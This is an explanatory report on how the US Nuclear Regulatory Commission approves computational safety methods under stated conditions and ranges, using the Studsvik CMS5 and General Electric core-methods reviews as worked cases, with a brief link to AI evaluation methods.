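# Staged and restricted approval of computational methods by regulators, and its use for AI evaluation methods

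## Computational methods and what it means to approve one

Regulators often have to rely on a calculation, without any measurement, to decide whether a reactor, a factory's smoke or a bank's reserves are safe enough. Nobody can check the calculation directly, because it describes an accident that hasn't happened, a factory that hasn't been built or a crisis that may never come. Agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, therefore approve the method of calculation as well as its result. They often give scoped approval, which permits a method only for stated purposes and ranges. An agency may accept a method for some designs and not others, within a certain range, or with an extra safety margin.

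### Why some safety questions end in a calculation

The standard nuclear example is the loss-of-coolant accident. A pipe breaks, the water that cools the fuel escapes, and an emergency system has to get new water into the core before the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) overheats. No one would break the largest pipe of a working power station to test this.

So the legal limit applies to a computed number. Under *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, text of July 2026), the "calculated maximum fuel element cladding temperature" may not exceed 2200 °F, about 1204 °C. The limits on cladding oxidation and hydrogen production also apply to calculated amounts. The plant's owner must repeat the calculation for enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to give assurance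 that the worst case is included.

Experiments also provide evidence, but mostly at reduced scale, and shrinking a reactor changes how it behaves. A vessel reduced to a tenth of its size in every direction has ten times as much wall area per litre of water, so it loses heat much faster. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a chapter of the plan NRC staff follow when reviewing applications, states that designing a test facility with complete similarity to the plant is difficult, if not impossible, in most cases. Engineers instead run small tests of single processes ("separate effects" tests) and larger tests of how the parts of a system interact ("integral effects" tests), and rely on the code to extend the findings to full size. Records from real plants can support the case for a code, but plant instruments usually give too little detail to test the individual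 models inside it.

Besides pipe breaks, the NRC uses codes to model fuel behaviour, radiation doses, the transport of radioactive material and the performance of materials, according to its *Computer Codes* page.

### What a method includes besides the code

"Computational method" here has the same wide sense as the eCFR's term "evaluation model". An evaluation model includes one or more computer programs and everything else that someone needs to apply them to a particular accident: the mathematical models, the assumptions, the procedure for handling inputs and outputs, the parameter values, and any part of the analysis done outside the software.

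The width matters because the same program can give different answers for different users. A user has to divide the plant into cells before running the code, and the NRC review plan treats that choice as a source of uncertainty. The user also selects options in the code, and the plan requires the options in the plant calculation to match the ones in the tests. The NRC's *Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1* (1999), a circular to plant owners, says that an approved method may include particular input values that its developers chose to keep the results conservative, meaning wrong on the safe side. It also warns that combining one vendor's code for the hottest channel in the core with another vendor's code for the course of the accident may not give a conservative answer.

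The equations are of two kinds. Field equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and they hold very widely. But they contain more unknowns than there are equations, so developers add closure relationships, many of which are curves fitted to experiments. These hold far less widely, and most restrictions on range come from them. The NRC plan gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, under which the heat leaving a surface is proportional to the temperature difference between the surface and the fluid. A code that relies on this law can't handle situations where much of the heat leaves as radiation, even though its field equations still hold.

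Some of these fitted relationships are important enough to get their own reviews. Boiling water cools reactor fuel cladding very well up to a certain power, beyond which cooling suddenly gets much worse. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a 2019 draft textbook by NRC staff, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues describe how the agency judges formulas that predict this point. They know of no complete theory of the phenomenon, so they treat the formulas as data-driven and assume no predictive ability beyond what comparison with experiments has demonstrated.

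### Verification, validation and the edge of the data

Verification, one of two kinds of check with similar names, tests whether the code solves its equations correctly. NRC reviewers look for comparisons of the code's results with exact mathematical solutions, and they check that the numerical procedure conserves mass and energy. A code can pass these checks even if its equations describe the physics incorrectly.

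Validation means checking whether a model's predictions match measurements. Kaizer and colleagues describe it as an accumulation of evidence that never really ends. People call a model validated once someone decides there is enough evidence for the purpose at hand.

In an invented example, a firm has a code that predicts the peak temperature of a heated rod from the power going into it, and the rod must stay below 1,000 degrees. The firm's test rig can deliver 0 to 70 units of power, and the firm takes measurements across that whole range. On average, the code's prediction is 7 degrees below the measured temperature. This average error, including its direction, is the *bias*. After the firm corrects for the bias by adding 7 degrees to each prediction, 19 out of 20 measurements lie within 20 degrees of the prediction. This remaining spread is a measure of the *uncertainty*, the range within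 which the true value plausibly lies. The *validation range*, the span of conditions over which the firm has compared predictions with measurements, is 0 to 70 units of power.

Now the firm wants to run the rod at 90 units. This is *extrapolation*, which means using a method outside its validation range. The code gives 970 degrees. Adding 7 for bias and 20 for uncertainty makes 997, just inside the limit.

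But the 7-degree shortfall was an average. Suppose the code was exactly right near zero power and 14 degrees low at 70 units. If the shortfall keeps growing at that rate, it reaches 18 degrees at 90 units, and the same calculation gives 1,008. This still assumes that nothing new happens to the rod between 70 and 90. If the coolant around it starts to boil at 80, the tests are no guide to the error at 90, and further statistical analysis of the old data won't reveal the problem.

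The eCFR text requires a similar sum for real methods. The owner must estimate the uncertainty of the calculation and allow for it, so that there is "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. Owners can instead build the method from features that the regulations prescribe. The NRC plan then does not require an estimate of the code's uncertainty, because that route aims for a demonstrably conservative result. For plants under a newer part of the regulations, the eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (text of July 2026) add that codes for the physical behaviour of the plant must be "qualified for the range of conditions for which they are to be used".

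Methods rarely depend on just one quantity, as in the rod example. The boiling formulas commonly depend on six or more, such as pressure and flow. Developers usually state the permitted range of each quantity separately, so the permitted region is a box. Kaizer and colleagues point out that much of this box can contain no test data. If all the low-pressure tests were at low flow, and all the high-pressure tests at high flow, then low pressure with high flow is inside both stated ranges but has no data behind it. A computer that checks the ranges one at a time will accept that combination. Reviewers therefore usually ask for plots of every pair of quantities, which reveal this kind of gap but could miss one that only appears when three or more quantities are considered together. Kaizer and colleagues say they know of no method that considers all the quantities at once.

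Reviewers may still approve a method that has little data in one region of its range. The developer may be able to show that the formula errs on the safe side in that region. For instance, many of the boiling formulas predict that the fuel can tolerate no power when the flow is zero, which is far too pessimistic and therefore acceptable. Or the developer may show that the fuel can never enter the region. If the developer can show neither, the reviewers may accept a deliberate bias on the prediction in that region alone.

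Good agreement with measurements can also mislead. If developers fit a formula to a set of data and then test it on the same data, the formula will look more accurate than it is. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that this reuse can add 2 to 3 percent to the uncertainty even of a well-formed model. Errors can also cancel. The NRC plan describes a code that predicted peak cladding temperatures well while the core refilled with water, even though it mispredicted the proportion of steam in the core, which strongly affects the temperature. Because errors that cancel in a test rig may not cancel in the plant, the reviewers compare predictions with measurements for all the important quantities, not just the one with a legal limit.

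### Approval of the method, of the user and of the plant

When someone says that a regulator "approved the calculation", they could mean any of three separate decisions.

When a regulator approves a computational method, it is making a decision about the calculation procedure. NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, has formulas for critical heat flux, the rate of heat flow at which boiling stops cooling the fuel properly. The NRC issued its final evaluation of a report on these formulas in August 2018, according to a letter from the company (NuScale Power, 2018). The NRC evaluated the formulas, not whether a NuScale reactor was safe to build.

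Whether a particular firm can use the method competently is a separate question. In its 1999 letter, the NRC reported that errors found in safety analyses with large codes were more often caused by the user than by the code. It asked plant owners who want to do their own analyses to train their staff, write in-house procedures that include the code's restrictions, compare their results with benchmark data, and keep the work under quality control. The approval is light, because an owner who follows these guidelines doesn't have to submit a detailed report for review. The owner notifies the NRC at least three months before first relying on the method in an application, and keeps the records available for audit. The arrangement covers only methods that the NRC has already accepted, and it excludes loss-of-coolant analysis.

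Approval of a method is also separate from approval of a plant, which has its own pipes, pumps, fuel and power level. A competent analyst using an approved method can find that a plant does not meet safety requirements, and a method that could never show this would be useless. General approval of a code also does not cover every plant it might be used for. The NRC plan allows for broad reviews of general-purpose codes, but says that such a review may find that the code lacks the geometry, physical processes or range of conditions needed for some of the plants and accidents its developers intended it to cover.

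### Four grades of permitted use

Regulators can approve a method more or less generously. The table lists four grades of approval and applies each to the invented rod at 90 units.

| Grade | What the user may do with the result | The rod at 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-basis use | Compare it with the legal or safety limit | 997 degrees against a limit of 1,000: the rod passes |
| Decision-basis use with added margin | Compare it with a limit that the regulator has tightened by a fixed amount | With a margin of 25 degrees the limit is 975: the rod fails, and the firm must lower the power or find a better case |
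| Sensitivity studies only | Show how far a conclusion depends on the choice of method or assumption, while another method supplies the deciding figure | The firm may report the 997 beside the deciding figure, but not in place of it |
| No use | Nothing, for this purpose | The firm needs another method, or tests up to 90 units |

This four-part scale summarizes, for comparison, practices that agencies describe in their own, rather varied terms. No statute or NRC rule contains the scale, and a real approval can have features of two grades.

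Each grade applies to a particular use of a code, so one code can hold several grades at once. The firm's code might have full decision-basis use up to 70 units, an added margin from 70 to 90, and no permission above 90. Such grades are compatible with the yes-or-no definition of credibility that Kaizer and colleagues use, in which people either can or can't trust a model for its intended purpose, because the answer may change with the purpose. The NRC's rule on changes at existing plants works in a similar way. An owner who wants to replace the method in the plant's safety report has to ask whether the agency has approved the new one "for the intended application", in the words of the NRC definition, and not just for some other application.

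The same problem arises for AI evaluation methods, which are the test tasks, scoring rules, software and ways of interpreting results that developers and governments use to measure what an AI system can do or tends to do. Nobody can safely stage the worst harms, so evaluators have to infer the danger from test scores. An evaluator may also have checked the method only on weaker systems or shorter tasks than the ones now in question, and is then in the same position as the firm with the rod at 90 units.

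The evidence on whether scoped approval could work for AI evaluation methods starts with the NRC's procedures and approval documents, followed by measurement campaigns, rulemaking records, error reports, tests of AI evaluations, and finally statutes and proposals.

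## How the NRC approves a method and writes conditions on its use

A company that wants the NRC to approve a method for repeated use submits a topical report, which many later applications can cite. NRC staff respond with a safety evaluation, a written review that states what they approve, why, and under what conditions. A staff instruction, LIC-500, sets out the steps between the two documents. Revision 9 of LIC-500, the NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), took effect in January 2022 and has a certification date of January 2027.

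The NRC first issued LIC-500 in August 2002. That October, it added a requirement that staff include conditions and limitations in the safety evaluation. In Revision 9, limitations define where a method applies, such as a range of pressures, and conditions specify what an applicant must supply or do to cite the report. Safety evaluations list both together, and both are restrictions that a user must meet, so "condition" can stand for either.

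CMS5, a set of programs sold by Studsvik Scandpower, is a useful example because the NRC approved it in 2017 and reviewed it again for a wider range in 2026. CMS5 models the core of a pressurized water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid. One program, CASMO5, models a two-dimensional slice of a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods). A second, SIMULATE5, uses those results to model the whole core, and a third passes data between them. Plant owners use the results to show that a core design stays within its fuel limits.

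### From submission to the "-A" version

LIC-500 divides the work into seven phases. The first is submission, usually after one or more optional meetings in which staff comment on the company's plans. Studsvik submitted its request for a wider range on 28 January 2025. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Topical Report SSP-14-P01/028-TR-S1*, dated 24 April 2026, it asked for three things:

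- a rise in the maximum enrichment (the share of uranium-235 in the fuel) from 5 to 10 percent
- a rise in the maximum burnup (the energy that a rod has produced per metric ton of uranium) from 62 to 80 gigawatt-days
- permission to use CMS5 for small modular reactors cooled by pressurized water

In phase two, NRC managers plan the work. They choose one of four kinds of review, which nominally take two years for a complex new report, one year for a simpler one, six months for a minor revision, and three months when the existing safety evaluation needs no changes. The company normally pays the full cost. In phase three, staff check whether the report is complete enough to review.

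The technical review begins in phase four. Staff write a draft safety evaluation, leaving "holes" where they lack information, and turn these into questions for the company. Anything they rely on has to go into the official file. Studsvik received its questions in September 2025 and answered in November. If a company can't answer a question properly, the staff may suspend or close the review. LIC-500 also allows them to restrict the use of the method instead, so a condition is sometimes a way to finish a review while information is still missing.

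The staff complete the draft in phase five, and companies used to have more say at this point. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2009) gave companies ten working days to identify trade secrets and another ten to point out factual errors or unclear wording. The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2018) still allowed comments on errors and on problems of interpretation. Under the 2022 revision, the staff ask companies only to identify trade secrets.

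Those comments could change the conditions. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Scandpower Inc. Topical Report SSP-14-P01/028-TR* (2017) ends with a table of Studsvik's comments on the draft, most of them about typing errors. But the draft had also limited burnup to 52 gigawatt-days, and when Studsvik proposed deleting the number, the NRC raised it to 62 instead. The 52 may have been an error, since the draft contained many. Studsvik also obtained a small change to the condition on software updates. The draft required updates to keep the error allowances "reported in" the topical report conservative. The final version refers to allowances "generated by exercising the methodology reported in" it, which leaves room to recalculate them.

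Under the 2022 revision of LIC-500, NRC staff and the company have to discuss any disagreement about conditions before the draft goes out. Staff are expected to talk to the company often enough that it understands the reasons for any condition in advance. In the second CMS5 review, staff told Studsvik about a possible limit on enrichment at a closed meeting on 29 December 2025. Studsvik narrowed its request two weeks later. The NRC published the outcome and its reasons, but outsiders had no part in the discussion that led to them.

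Phase six is the final safety evaluation, which the NRC issued about fifteen months after Studsvik's submission. In phase seven the company republishes its report, adding the NRC's letter and evaluation and either the questions and answers or a table of the changes they led to. It also adds "-A" to the report's identifier to mark it as approved. NRC staff check that the technical content hasn't changed since their review, then sign a form stating that applicants may cite the report. NRC lawyers also have to decide whether the evaluation counts as a "rule" that the agency must send to Congress.

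To change an approved report, the company must repeat the procedure. The NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure*, a web page last updated in August 2025, tells companies to leave the "-A" off a revision when they submit it. A company can also ask the NRC to classify an obsolete report as withdrawn, after which licence applications can no longer cite it.

### What the reviewers examine

LIC-500 covers the procedure, and other documents cover the technical questions. For accident calculations, the NRC uses section 15.0.2 of its Standard Review Plan, described earlier. Regulatory Guide 1.203 provides matching guidance for the companies that develop the methods. Section 15.0.2 has six areas of review: documentation, the model itself, the choice of important physical processes, comparison with tests, uncertainty, and quality assurance.

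The third area determines how much work the others need. Before testing a code, its developers have to describe the accident and rank its processes by their effect on the result. High-ranked processes need accurate models and thorough testing, but rough models are enough for low-ranked ones. The same code may need a separate ranking for each accident. Experts base much of the first ranking on judgement. According to the plan, this judgement can be subjective, so developers should revise the ranking as they get results from tests and calculations. Reviewers can also run their own calculations to check the ranking.

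Developers must compare the method with tests using the same frozen version they submit because, according to the plan, even "small" changes can affect results that nobody expected them to affect. Without a frozen version, a company could unintentionally validate one version of the code and sell another because its programmers kept improving it.

Some of the plan's requirements are meant to prevent misuse. Reviewers look for a manual that specifies which options a user must select for each kind of calculation. They also confirm that the code stops with an error message when a required input is missing or out of range, or that an independent person checks the inputs for these problems. An automatic stop is the strongest way to enforce a numerical condition, because it works even if no one has read the safety evaluation. But it only works for quantities that the code takes as input, and, as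 with the boiling formulas, each input can be within its range even though no test data cover the combination.

Small changes to an approved method can get a smaller review. Under the plan, reviewers should consider how new the change is, how complex the accident is, how conservative the whole method is, and how much the plant itself is changing. A company can't justify a smaller review by pointing to one conservative formula, because an optimistic formula elsewhere may outweigh it.

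CMS5 doesn't model accidents of this kind, so its reviewers used the chapter on nuclear design instead. It sets no specific criteria for analytical methods, but it calls for state-of-the-art methods and for experiments that cover the full range of use, or a justification where they don't. Allowing a justification leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement, and the second CMS5 review shows how they used it.

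### Why the NRC stopped at 8 percent

Studsvik had listed enrichments of up to 10 percent in 2017 as well, but the NRC approved the method only up to 5 percent. The main evidence came from 63 operating cycles (the periods between refuellings) at seven reactor units, whose fuel was enriched to between 2.15 and 4.95 percent. Studsvik also had a comparison with a rod that reached a burnup of 72.6 gigawatt-days, but the NRC approved the method only up to 62.

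Studsvik also used the 63 cycles to set the method's error allowances, which the NRC calls nuclear reliability factors. A plant owner applies them to CMS5's predictions to cover bias and uncertainty, much as the firm with the heated rod added 7 degrees and then 20. For one measure of local power, Studsvik sorted 187,882 comparisons between prediction and measurement, starting with the worst underprediction, and took the 9,239th as its limit.

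Five percent of 187,882 is about 9,394, so a limit at the 9,394th place would cover 95 percent of the comparisons. But the comparisons are only a sample, and another sample might have been worse. The usual formula therefore moves the limit 155 places towards the bad end, to the 9,239th, to give 95 percent confidence that it covers 95 percent of all such cases. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but neighbouring points in the same core at the same moment are not, so the real confidence is probably lower than 95 percent.

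Studsvik then combined this error with the error for the difference between a single rod and its whole assembly. It took the square root of the sum of the squares, so errors of 3 and 4 percent, for example, would combine to 5 percent rather than 7. Finally, it set the reliability factors wider than the statistics required, so that small software updates would not immediately make them too narrow. The factors aren't public because Studsvik asked the NRC to treat them as trade secrets, and the published evaluation has blank brackets in their place.

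Studsvik had not changed the method by 2025. In the second review, the NRC had to decide whether the old factors would still cover the errors at higher enrichment.

Studsvik compared CASMO5 with five critical experiments, in which researchers arrange a small amount of fuel so that it just sustains a chain reaction. Four of the experiments took place at the Kurchatov Institute in the 1960s. The NRC staff noticed that CASMO5's errors were larger and more scattered than in the 2017 comparisons, and asked Studsvik why the old factors should still apply.

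Studsvik attributed the discrepancies to the experiments. Predictions from MCNP6, a slower and more detailed code, also differed from some of the experimental results, which suggested that the written descriptions of the experiments were incomplete. A more detailed treatment of neutron scattering improved CASMO5's predictions, which suggested that the cause was the experiments' unusual geometry rather than the enrichment. Separate calculations by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the NRC also suggested that the experiments were less precise than reported.

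The staff agreed that geometry probably accounted for some of the bias but could not establish that it accounted for all of it. Good agreement between CASMO5 and MCNP6 could not settle the question because both codes used the same nuclear data, so they could agree and still both be wrong.

The staff divided the new data at 8 percent and ran Welch's t-test, which checks whether the averages of two sets of numbers differ by more than chance would explain, even if one set is more scattered. Below 8 percent, the average error was comparable to those in the older experiments and the data from operating plants. Above 8 percent, it differed significantly from the averages in all the other sets, including the new experiments below 8 percent. The staff concluded that the old factors still applied up to 8 percent, but that more data would be needed to conclude the same above that level.

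The t-test supports withholding approval above 8 percent more strongly than granting it below, because a significant difference is a good reason to withhold approval, whatever caused it. Below 8 percent, the test found no clear difference, but it could have missed a real one if there were few data points, and the evaluation doesn't give the number. The test also compares averages, while the reliability factors have to cover scatter as well. The staff attributed the extra scatter to measurement error in the experiments. They also considered the agreement with MCNP6, which supported the same conclusion, but the case for 8 percent still rests partly on judgement.

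The staff considered adding margin by applying a penalty to the reliability factors for use between 8 and 10 percent. Studsvik preferred to limit its request to 8 percent rather than define and justify a penalty. In unusual wording, the NRC "assessed" CMS5 up to 10 percent but "approved" it only up to 8 percent. A plant owner who wants to go above 8 percent must show that the existing factors still apply or propose a penalty, and the NRC will review each case.

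The staff approved everything Studsvik requested on burnup, but on weaker evidence. Studsvik's supplement did not compare CASMO5 with measurements on high-burnup fuel. During an audit, the company cited a conference paper in which other researchers had used the code on fuel samples of up to 120 gigawatt-days, and the errors were small. The staff could not tell how carefully those researchers had run the code, so they treated the paper as supporting evidence only. They based their approval of CASMO5 mainly on a comparison with SERPENT2, another code that calculates fuel consumption in a similar way and from the same nuclear data. For SIMULATE5, the staff had measurements on rods from the North Anna power station, but only up to 72.6 gigawatt-days. They approved the code up to 80 because they could not identify any specific problem that would make its predictions worse between 72.6 and 80.

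The NRC therefore limited its approval where measurements disagreed with the code, but approved the full range where measurements were scarce and showed no problem. The staff had reasons for treating the two cases differently. They had found a bias only in the first case, and owners continue to compare the code with their operating reactors, which should reveal a gradual drift. Even so, a company that compared the two decisions might conclude that it has little to gain from looking for data that disagree with its code.

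For small modular reactors, the staff relied on CMS5's performance on a small test core that leaked many neutrons, as small reactors do. They declined to rely on an earlier approval of CMS5 for NuScale's design because future designs may differ greatly from NuScale's. They also required each applicant to work out its own error allowances or justify using the general ones.

### Kinds of condition

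The table sorts conditions by what they restrict. The examples come from the 2026 evaluation of CMS5, except the one on later data, which is an illustration in LIC-500.

| Kind of condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | The fuel assembly must have a square grid of between 14 by 14 and 17 by 17 positions |
| Numerical range | Enrichment may not exceed 8 percent without further justification, and the average burnup of a rod may not exceed 80 gigawatt-days per metric ton |
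| Code version | Studsvik may correct errors and add features if the error allowances remain conservative, but new models, correlations or solution methods need NRC approval |
| Companion analysis | Anyone who runs CASMO5 on its own between 8 and 10 percent enrichment must also show that no significant bias exists |
| Later data | An applicant must supply data or analysis from its own plant to show that the plant meets the acceptance criteria |
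| Case-by-case review | An owner who wants to use the full method between 8 and 10 percent needs NRC approval for that plant |

The purpose of some conditions is hard to guess from their wording. CMS5's list limits gadolinium, a neutron absorber that manufacturers mix into some fuel rods, to 12 percent of the fuel's weight. The NRC kept this limit in 2026 because of a formula for how well fuel conducts heat. For rods that contain gadolinium, the formula is valid only up to a burnup of 50 gigawatt-days. If a rod starts with 12 percent or less, almost all the gadolinium is gone by then, and the formula for ordinary fuel, which is valid up to 90 gigawatt-days, can be used instead. Someone who knew only the wording might raise the limit without realizing that this could take the formula outside its valid range, which is a good reason to record the purpose of each condition next to it.

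The 2026 evaluation does this only in part. An asterisk marks the five items that are new or replace old ones. Three of them refer to the part of the evaluation that explains them, but the other two, the burnup limit and the restriction on new models, do not. For the conditions without an asterisk, a reader has to go back to the 2017 evaluation.

### What makes a condition checkable

Suppose a regulator approved the code for the heated rod from the earlier example on the condition that "the method should be used with caution at high power." Nobody could prove that an analyst had broken this condition, because it gives no number for "high," doesn't say what action "caution" requires, and would apply equally to next year's version of the code.

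A checkable version might read:

> The user may use version 3.2 of the code, with the standard input options, to calculate the deciding temperature for type A rods from 0 to 70 units of power. Above 70 and up to 90 units, the user must compare the corrected result with 975 degrees instead of 1,000. The method is not approved above 90 units. The calculation file must state the code version, input options, rod type and highest power. The regulator will remove the 25-degree margin once 19 out of 20 corrected predictions lie within 20 degrees of new temperature measurements taken between 70 and 90 units.

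An inspector with the calculation file could now tell within minutes whether the analyst had complied, mainly because the condition gives numbers with units and names a version. The requirement to record certain facts is equally important, because an inspector can't check a limit on power if the file doesn't record the power. The last sentence states what evidence would remove the added margin, so the firm knows which tests are worth paying for.

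By this standard, some of the conditions on CMS5 are better than others. The 8 percent limit is easy to check. The condition on running CASMO5 alone is harder to check because it requires a demonstration that "no significant biases exist" but sets no threshold for "significant." The fuel density range is described as "typical." The NRC's 2017 list of structural materials named stainless steel and two nickel alloys but was explicitly not limited to them, so read literally it excluded no material.

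The NRC dealt with that last problem in a footnote nine years later. The staff now read the condition as covering materials in the validation database and any others similar enough in composition to make no significant difference to how neutrons behave. This is an improvement, though the NRC again left "significant" undefined.

Loosely worded conditions can be useful. A closed list of alloys would force an owner to ask permission for a harmless change in an alloy's composition, and the NRC's policy is to avoid unnecessary restrictions. If the case will come back to NRC reviewers anyway, as with enrichments between 8 and 10 percent, they can decide then what counts as adequate. But a condition needs to specify a number if an analyst will apply it alone, with a deadline and a preferred answer.

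### How a condition comes to bind a plant

The NRC addresses its safety evaluation to the company that sells the method, so the conditions must still reach the plants that use it. The approval letter is the first step. In 2017 the NRC told Studsvik that applicants could cite the CMS5 report "to the extent specified and under the limitations delineated" in the report and the evaluation. The approved report must include the letter and the evaluation, so anyone who obtains it also receives the conditions.

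A plant owner who wants to use the method then applies to the NRC, citing the report and supplying whatever the conditions require. NRC reviewers check that the method fits the plant but don't repeat their review of the method itself. If the owner wants to depart from the report, the NRC reviews the departure for that plant. An owner who applies too early can't know the conditions, so the NRC told owners in its 2009 instruction to wait for the draft evaluation before citing a report.

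Lawyers might not read the conditions until the first application cites the safety evaluation. The NRC's 2022 instruction requires legal review before the evaluation's release in some cases, for instance when it concerns a new type of reactor or when an applicant plans to cite it within eighteen months. In other cases the project manager may skip this review, and then writes "NOT REVIEWED" in the space for the lawyers' agreement.

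Once the NRC has approved the application, the method becomes part of the plant's safety report, which describes the plant and the analyses behind its licence. Under Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, the owner then needs prior approval for any departure from a method in the report. Changing part of the existing method is a departure unless the results are essentially the same or conservative, meaning closer to the limit than before. The owner may therefore make the method more pessimistic without prior approval. Switching to a different method is a departure unless the NRC has approved the new one "for the intended application".

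The words "for the intended application" give the conditions their force. Suppose an owner wants to switch to CMS5 for a core with fuel enriched to 6 percent. The approved range includes that enrichment, so if the other conditions are met, the change of method needs no further NRC review, though the fuel itself might well need one. If the fuel is enriched to 9 percent, the NRC hasn't approved CMS5 for the intended application, and the owner has to apply. The owner's own staff decide whether the planned use is inside the approval, so a vague condition causes trouble at this step.

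The 2017 letter gives no expiry date for the approval, but it requires Studsvik to revise the report or justify it again if the NRC's requirements change in a way that affects the report. Plant owners who cite the report must then justify its continued use or redo their analysis with the revised version.

After that, compliance depends on the analysts. Owners who follow the NRC's 1999 letter on the qualification of users have at least put the code's restrictions into their own procedures. Approval documents can show that a condition exists, why the staff wrote it and which applications it should affect, but not whether an analyst looked up the enrichment limit before running the code. The NRC's final check of the "-A" version can't show this either, because it only compares one text with another. Evidence of compliance has to come from inspections and from the reports that owners and vendors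 must file when they find errors.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Much of this arrangement may change. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In 2026 the agency published one large part of its response, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, as a proposed rule with 45 days for public comment. The proposal has no legal force until the agency issues a final rule, so for now section 50.59 applies in its existing form. The Part 50 limits on emergency cooling described earlier come from the regulations as of July 2026.

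The proposal would let plant owners make method changes that now require NRC review under section 50.59. In return, a new section 50.221, on the credibility of modelling and simulation, would require them to adopt an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The NRC presents this as a move from fixed requirements to structured processes led by the owners, and as a way to make advanced methods easier to introduce.

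The proposal would extend the approach of the 1999 letter. At present an owner can show that its staff are competent to run a method that the NRC has accepted. Under the proposal, an owner with an acceptable programme could also change the method. The NRC would approve the organization that does the calculation instead of the calculation itself. An owner could then apparently go beyond a limit like CMS5's 8 percent after its own validation work, at least under the rule on methods.

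The case for this is reasonable. More than eight years passed between the 5 percent limit on CMS5 and its replacement, though NRC review took only fifteen months of that. An owner with good data may also know more about its own core than a reviewer does. The same proposal would set requirements for fuel enriched above 5 percent, so demand for wider ranges is likely to grow. But Studsvik examined the experiments above 5 percent and concluded that the old error allowances held up to 10 percent. The NRC staff divided the data at 8 percent and found the bias above it. An owner changing a method under its own programme would be responsible for finding that kind of problem.

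## A penalty imposed and partly removed: General Electric's core methods

Studsvik accepted a narrower range for CMS5 rather than define and justify a penalty, but in an earlier case the NRC had approved the wider range and imposed the penalty. In January 2008, the NRC allowed plant owners to use General Electric's core codes for reactors running well above their original power if they tightened a safety limit to cover doubts about the codes. Four years later, after the company submitted new measurements, the NRC removed part of this added margin. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation of Supplement 2 to NEDC-33173P*, from March 2012, gives the reasons for both decisions.

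NEDC-33173P is the General Electric topical report that the NRC calls the interim methods report. The company's nuclear business became GE-Hitachi while the case was under way.

### The critical power ratio and its safety limit

The reactors in this case are boiling water reactors, in which water boils inside the core and the steam drives the turbine. Water flows up through each bundle of fuel rods. A bundle's critical power is the power at which boiling stops cooling the rods properly, and its critical power ratio is its critical power divided by its actual power. A bundle that produces 7 megawatts and has a critical power of 9.1 megawatts has a ratio of 1.3. Higher ratios are safer, and the limit applies to the lowest ratio in the core.

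Any ratio above 1 would be enough if analysts knew every quantity exactly. Because they don't, they calculate a safety limit statistically, allowing for errors in the power, the water flow and the plant's instruments. The limit is the ratio at which 99.9 percent of the rods in the core should avoid the breakdown in cooling, according to GE-Hitachi's *Applicability of GE Methods to Expanded Operating Domains* (2017). In a core of 764 bundles with about 90 rods each, the remaining 0.1 percent is about 70 rods. Larger uncertainties raise the limit.

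A plant has to keep the ratio above the safety limit by some margin, because an event such as a turbine trip can lower the ratio before the reactor shuts down. Analysts set the operating limit by adding an allowance for the worst such event to the safety limit.

Suppose the safety limit is 1.10 and the allowance is 0.24 (both figures are invented). The operating limit is then 1.34, and a bundle with a critical power of 10 megawatts is allowed to produce at most 10 ÷ 1.34, or 7.46 megawatts. If the regulator adds 0.02 to the safety limit, the operating limit rises to 1.36 and the bundle's maximum falls to 7.35 megawatts, about 1.5 percent less. The plant as a whole may lose less than that, because only the hottest bundles are near the limit and the owner may be able to arrange the fuel so that other bundles make up the difference. But this makes the core harder to design and may use more fuel.

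### Why higher power took the codes beyond their data

An extended power uprate lets an owner run a reactor at up to 120 percent of its original licensed power. MELLLA+ ("maximum extended load line limit analysis plus") is a wider operating range that allows high power with a lower flow of water through the core.

Both changes increase the amount of steam. Steam is much less dense than water and slows neutrons less, which changes how the power is distributed among the rods. At the top of the hottest bundles, steam takes up 85 to 90 percent of the space under an extended power uprate and more than 90 percent under MELLLA+, according to the NRC.

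General Electric's main codes are TGBLA06, which models a slice of a bundle, and PANAC11, which models the whole core, the same division as between CASMO5 and SIMULATE5. The plant's computer also uses PANAC11 during operation, because no instrument measures the power of an individual bundle. Probes that travel up and down inside the core take readings between groups of four bundles, and the code divides each group's power among the four. GE-Hitachi therefore treats the uncertainty in a bundle's power as a combination of the error in the group's power and the error in dividing it.

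The company had estimated the bundle error from measurements at three American plants, Quad Cities, Hatch and Millstone, where the fuel had 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 rod positions. Modern bundles have 10 by 10 positions, and some of the rods stop partway up, which put the fuel outside the validation range. The operating conditions had also moved beyond that range.

The NRC addressed this with two conditions. Limitation 4 added 0.02 to the safety limit for extended power uprates because the errors in bundle power and pin power (the power of a single rod) might have grown, with 0.01 for each. Limitation 5 added 0.03 for MELLLA+. The NRC added the extra 0.01 because low flow generally leaves less margin and because both errors might increase with the ratio of power to flow.

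General Electric promised new measurements in November 2006, before the NRC had issued a draft evaluation. The NRC issued the draft in March 2007 and the final evaluation on 17 January 2008, according to correspondence in GE Energy Nuclear's *Applicability of GE Methods to Expanded Operating Domains*. It issued a corrected version in July 2009 to fix editorial errors. The added margin let the staff finish their review and owners use the codes before the promised data arrived.

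### Bundle scans at Cofrentes

The new data came from gamma scans, which show where a core has recently produced its power. Fission produces barium-140, which decays with a half-life of about thirteen days into lanthanum-140, which gives off gamma rays of a known energy. After the reactor shuts down, technicians move a shielded detector along the fuel and count these gamma rays. Where the count is high, the fuel produced a lot of power in the last weeks of the cycle. General Electric had used the same technique for its original error estimates, so it could compare the old and new results directly.

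The data on bundle power came from Cofrentes, a Spanish reactor with 624 bundles, at the end of cycles 13 and 15. The owner buys fuel from more than one manufacturer, so each core contained a mixture of designs, some from a competitor of General Electric. The NRC staff considered this a particularly challenging test for any company's codes.

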